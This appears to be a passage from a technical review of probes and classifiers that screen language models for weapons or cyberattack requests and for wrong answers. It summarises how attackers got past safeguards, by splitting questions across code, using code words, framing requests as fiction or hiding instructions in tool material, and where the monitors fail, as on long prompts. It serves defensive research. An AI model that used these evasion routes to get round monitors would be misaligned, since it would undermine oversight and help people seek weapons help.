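Averaging the scores misses the harmful passage in both prompts, and taking the highest score wrongly flags the stray token. Only the last rule classifies all three cases correctly, though it would miss a harmful passage of two or three tokens.

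An attention probe averages the tokens' scores using learned weights. Each token's weight is the exponential of a second learned score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. If each harmful token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, ten harmful tokens account for 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only 0.15% in a prompt of a million. Like a plain average, an attention probe can therefore fail on long prompts because the ordinary tokens together outweigh the few harmful ones.

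### The probe that screens Claude

Cunningham's group at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its system to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked the prompt and the answer with separate classifiers. Attackers got past it by splitting a forbidden question across pieces of computer code for the model to reassemble, or by having the model answer in code words that looked harmless without the prompt. The new system judges the answer together with the prompt as the model writes.

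A linear probe first scores every exchange, using activations from all layers of the protected model. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. The final score combines both:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 combine to give −0.15. The probe can use a low threshold for flagging exchanges, because a flagged exchange only goes on to a closer check.

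Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with the same harmless sentences as a harmless one. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give those sentences a probability of harm of about one half. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens and then weight the loss at each position by the exponential of the averaged score. If the averaged score is −3 early in a harmful exchange and 2 later on, the weights are in the ratio 0.05 to 7.39, so the later position gets 99% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives the most weight to positions where the probe wrongly assigns a high score.

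The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information from the model. Its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier and beat a smaller one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It performed worse when it used fewer layers. The probe and the Haiku classifier worked better together than either did alone, and their scores on these attacks were less closely correlated than those of the two text classifiers. This is a good reason to read activations even when a text classifier is available.

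The table compares four complete systems. A "serious breach" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Computation is relative to the first system.

| System | Computation | Serious breaches | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
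| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large. Anthropic's announcement of the system, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that the earlier classifiers added 23.7% to compute. If that earlier system resembles the first row, the new one adds less than 1%.

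The gain in robustness is much less certain. At the third system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 breaches on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of the attackers' skill, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between tests. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got all eight questions answered, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. But paid participants attacking the third system didn't find one either, and experts outside that programme later found such jailbreaks for it.

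The refusal rate was measured in December 2025, when the system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. Out of a million exchanges, it would send about 55,000 to the second classifier and refuse 500. Some of the refused exchanges may have been real attacks, so the false refusal rate is at most 0.05%. The system's overall refusal rate is far below the 0.38% reported for the earlier system, but slightly above the rates for the two systems in the middle of the table.

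### The probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind, which informed probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. The paper's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because defenders ask many of the same questions. They use only the prompt's activations, taken from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

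The group's tests are unusually informative because they separate different kinds of prompt. The harmless prompts include ordinary requests and security questions that only sound dangerous, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens of code, with or without an attack request inserted. In the conversations, a harmful aim emerges only over several turns. For the "disguised" attacks, another model rewrote each request as part of a story.

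The table gives percentages. Kramár's group selected the "windowed" probe, which combines learned weights with the highest average over ten tokens. The last row gives the results of asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to judge the prompt.

| Detector | False alarms: ordinary | Security questions | Long | Missed attacks: short | Long | Conversations | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
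| Linear, moving average | 1.0 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Windowed attention | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The probes perform within about five points of one another on short attacks but differ widely on long ones. The plain average misses 99.1% of the long attacks and the attention probe misses 87.9%, as the dilution argument predicts. The moving average catches nearly all of them but flags 13.6% of long harmless prompts, presumably because some of the 900,000 positions will score highly by chance. The windowed probe largely avoids both problems, even though it was trained without long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

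The choice of pooling rule matters more than small refinements. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This lowered their overall error measure by a median of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for changing the type of probe.

The windowed probe still misses about a quarter of attacks in conversations and two-fifths of disguised requests, which is a serious weakness. Its overall error is only 2.6%, but that measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting is sensible for a service with few attackers, where false alarms quickly outnumber attacks, but the overall figure does not show how many attacks get through. The group also states that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

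Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind recommends a cascade. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends it to a language model otherwise. The probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the language model's compute, and consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either detector alone. The error bars were wide, so the cascade may be no more accurate than Flash, but it would still use far less compute.

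Anthropic cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when it analyzed its probe, so the analysis doesn't show whether the probe would work well on prompts of a million tokens. In one respect, the probe's task is easier than detecting malicious questions about software flaws, because few people have an innocent reason to ask detailed questions about nerve agents, whereas programmers routinely ask about software flaws.

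### Prompts unlike the training prompts

Published detection rates for probes often come from tests on the same datasets used to train them. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that the resulting near-perfect accuracy is too optimistic, and that such probes fail to generalise to malicious prompts from other datasets. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are all blunt one-line questions and the harmless ones are chatty, a probe can separate them perfectly by style.

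*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested this on 29 datasets with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It trained each probe on 28 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, with the threshold fixed in advance. The paper concludes that the probes learn a mixture of harmful intent and surface features specific to each dataset. The probes ranked differently on different datasets. On InjecAgent, which contains instructions hidden in material that a model reads while using tools, the simple linear probe detected the largest share of attacks, and one of Google DeepMind's more elaborate designs detected the smallest.

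*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) applies the earlier idea of comparing an input with genuine examples to jailbreaks that conceal a harmful goal behind an innocent framing, such as a request for a film script. Its method, FrameShield, isolates the part of the activations that represents the framing, builds a reference set from harmless prompts and flags prompts that lie unusually far from it. For most of the models tested, accuracy was only slightly lower on goals absent from the calibration data, though prompts can also be unfamiliar in other ways. A detector that models harmless prompts doesn't need an example of every kind of attack, but it may also flag new kinds of harmless requests.

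*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also found that jailbreaks affect the activations. The average size of the activations was broadly similar for harmless and jailbreak prompts, and the differences appeared only in particular layers. Bypassing the layers most associated with jailbreaks stopped 78 of 100 attacks but disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts. With so few prompts, the true disruption rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 12%, and even 2% would be 40 times Anthropic's refusal rate.

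### Distance from earlier correct answers

Language models often state false things fluently, even in response to harmless prompts. The simplest measure of confidence is the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Uncertainty about the wording can lower this number as much as uncertainty about the facts. If a model is equally likely to answer "Paris" or "It's Paris" when asked for the capital of France, each answer gets a probability of at most one half, even if the model never names another city.

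Vazhentsev's group instead adapted the Mahalanobis distance used for image classifiers. Averaging the token representations of an answer and measuring the distance of the average had worked little better than chance in most of their tests. Their method measures every token separately:

1. The model answers a set of training questions, and the researchers keep the tokens of the answers that were right or good enough.
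2. At each layer, they compute the mean and covariance of those tokens.
3. For a new answer, they calculate the distance of every token at every layer and average over the tokens.
4. A linear regression combines the layers' averages, after PCA has reduced them to ten numbers, into a prediction of the answer's quality.

The best versions subtract the distance to a background collection of generated text, so that a token doesn't count as suspicious merely because it is unusual in general. They also include the sequence probability.

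Keeping only the good answers in step 1 is essential because the distance then measures how closely an answer resembles the model's earlier successes, which is more useful here than its resemblance to text in general. On two datasets, this filtering improved the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on the scale described next.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well a confidence score picks out bad answers. The researchers reject answers one by one, starting with the least certain, and plot the average quality of those that remain. If A is the area under this curve, then

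PRR = ( A(method) − A(random) ) / ( A(perfect) − A(random) )

If the area is 0.70 for the method, 0.60 for random rejection and 0.80 for a perfect ranking, the PRR is 0.5. A PRR of 0 means the method does no better than random rejection, and a negative PRR means it does worse.

The table gives the PRR for Llama-3.1-8B on five of the eleven datasets. In the last column, the regression had no training examples from the dataset it was tested on.

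| Dataset | Sequence probability | Distances and sequence probability | The same, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| SamSum (summaries of chats) | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 |

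The distances helped a lot on familiar medical questions and exams, but did worse than the sequence probability alone on unfamiliar medical questions. A more conservative hybrid of the two scores matched (to within 0.001) or beat the sequence probability on all five left-out datasets.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also used the method to find false claims in longer texts generated by Mistral 7B. The distances alone had an AUC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for the best measure based on output probabilities. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.750, so the activations evidently contain some information that the output probabilities lack. The best versions of the method add 5 to 8% to the running time, while methods that generate several answers and compare them add 315 to 700%.

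### Probes for correctness and disagreement

A more direct approach is to label each answer right or wrong and train a probe to predict the label. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this with activations recorded after the model had read the question but before it began to answer. They tested three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted correctness on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' own statements of confidence. Probe scores also tended to be low when a model answered "I don't know".

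*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes transfer reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain but not consistently to other domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

A probe can also score well without assessing the answer. If a model gets 90 of 100 geography questions right and 30 of 100 chess questions, a probe that recognises only the subject, and gives every geography answer the same high score and every chess answer the same low one, has an AUC of 0.81. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) checked for this by including the difficulty of the question in its baseline. Early in the model's reasoning, the activations added little to this baseline when all questions were pooled, but they could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A measure of difficulty may be enough for deciding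 which questions to pass on to a person, but choosing between two answers to the same question requires the comparison within a question.

A correctness probe's output looks like a probability, so its calibration matters too. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) of 0.157 for a small Qwen3 model and 0.121 for a larger one. How good these scores are depends on how often the models succeed. If a model is right 80% of the time, always predicting 0.8 gives a Brier score of 0.16 without reading any activations. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) calibrates its probes with conformal prediction on a validation set, which gives the usual coverage guarantee as long as new prompts come from the same source.

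Correct answers to train on can be expensive to collect, and Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid the need for them. They train on disagreement between answers. For each training question, the model writes ten answers, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ · ln pₖ

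Ten answers that all mean "Paris" have an entropy of 0, while five for Naples, three for Rome and two for Berlin have an entropy of 1.03. Kossen's group split questions into high and low entropy and trained a linear probe to predict a question's group from the activations for a single answer. After training, the probe needs no extra answers, so it avoids most of the computation required to measure disagreement directly.

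The tests covered five models, including the versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 70 billion weights, and four collections of questions. The probes predicted high entropy with an AUC between about 0.7 and 0.95, and did almost as well when they used activations from before the answer began. One of the highest results was on BioASQ, a biomedical collection, because it contains many yes-or-no questions. These leave little room for disagreement, so a probe can do well by recognising the form of the question.

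Another experiment is better evidence that the probes track real uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had never seen such passages in training.

Disagreement probes performed about as well as correctness probes at finding wrong answers on familiar tasks. On a task left out of training, they did better for every model, by 0.105 AUC for Mistral 7B, 0.077 for the smaller Llama-2 and 0.022 to 0.079 for the larger one. Kossen's group suggests that disagreement is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. But if a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time, its entropy is 0, so even a perfect disagreement probe would miss the error.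 Generating ten answers and comparing them still worked better than the probes, but it takes more computation.

### How far the probes carry

The studies so far used different models and datasets, and their test data differed in how unfamiliar it was, so their claims about new subjects are hard to compare. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes under common conditions and made the training data progressively less like the test data. The table gives the PRR for Llama-3.1-8B on short answers.

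| Method | Same dataset | Test dataset left out | Several datasets, other tasks | One dataset, another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Correctness probe, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Token distances and sequence probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Sequence probability alone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe performs slightly better than the sequence probability, which needs no training, on familiar data, but much worse on all other data. One hybrid of token distances and sequence probability scored 0.59 when the test dataset was left out of the training data, so the encouraging result from Vazhentsev's group holds up in that mild test. But the same hybrid scored between −0.14 and 0.25 when the training data were less similar to the test data.

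The choice of layer matters much more on unfamiliar data. The middle and last layers differ by 0.09 when the probe is trained and tested on the same dataset, and by 0.49 when it is trained on several other tasks. *False Sense of Security* used the last layer in its tests, which may account for part of the failure it found, though detecting harmful prompts and detecting wrong answers are different problems. Averaging the activations over the whole answer was also more reliable than using only the final token.

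Every method does worse on long answers. The middle-layer probe drops from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the sequence probability scores −0.01. The automatic score used to judge whether a long answer is right may be part of the problem. When a language model judged the answers instead, the same probe scored 0.08 to 0.14.

Stacey and colleagues also looked into why the probes fail. A linear probe trained on each dataset separately still works, so the activations still contain information about correctness, but the relation between the two changes from one dataset to the next. A probe trained on trivia therefore measures along the wrong direction when it scores a summary, though it still gives a confident score.

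The proposed remedy, Hybrid Back-Off, computes the Mahalanobis distance between a new answer and the probe's training examples, a comparison that the probe itself leaves out. It relies on the probe when the distance is small and more on the sequence probability as the distance grows. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, it scores 0.66 on the same dataset, 0.61 with the test dataset left out and 0.57 in the other two settings. The last figure equals the score of the sequence probability alone, so on truly unfamiliar data the method helps only by ignoring the probe. This is still useful, since the probe alone would have scored about 0.3. On long answers, the method falls back on a measure that is no better than guessing, and its score on familiar data drops to 0.20, below the probe's 0.32. The published version also ranks a whole set of answers at once, so a live service would need to adapt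 it.

### Back to the training text

Hybrid Back-Off, FrameShield and the token distances all compare an input or answer with real examples that a researcher collected after the model was trained. These comparisons can show that a probe is being used on data unlike its own training examples, but not whether the model's training text contained anything that supports its answer. A probe might correctly learn that a model is usually right about chemistry, and so give high confidence to a claim about a compound that appears nowhere in the model's training text.

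Researchers have begun to trace language models' answers back to their training text despite its size. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. The method requires access to the training text, so outsiders can't use it to check most commercial models. As with the nearest training images, a matching passage may not have shaped the answer, and it may also be false.

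*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) goes after influence instead of similarity, with a method called DABGO. It makes two altered copies of the model, one through gradient descent and one through gradient ascent, and compares the loss of each training sample under the two. If each copy is one small step of size η away from the original, so that one makes the output t more likely and the other less, the loss on a training sample z differs between them by about

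2η · ∇L(z)·∇L(t)

This value is large when learning z and learning t push the weights in the same direction. It is the influence formula for image classifiers without the Hessian, the part that makes the formula hard to compute for a large network. DABGO also avoids calculating a separate gradient for every training sample, because it needs only each sample's loss under the two copies. The paper reports strong agreement with the influence measured by retraining models from scratch.

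DABGO still has to alter the model and evaluate the candidate samples for each output it explains, so it is better suited to investigating a few disputed answers than to screening live traffic. A service could use a probe to choose which answers to investigate. Attribution with DABGO would then show which samples raised the probability of an answer, but a person would still have to read those samples to judge whether they support the answer.
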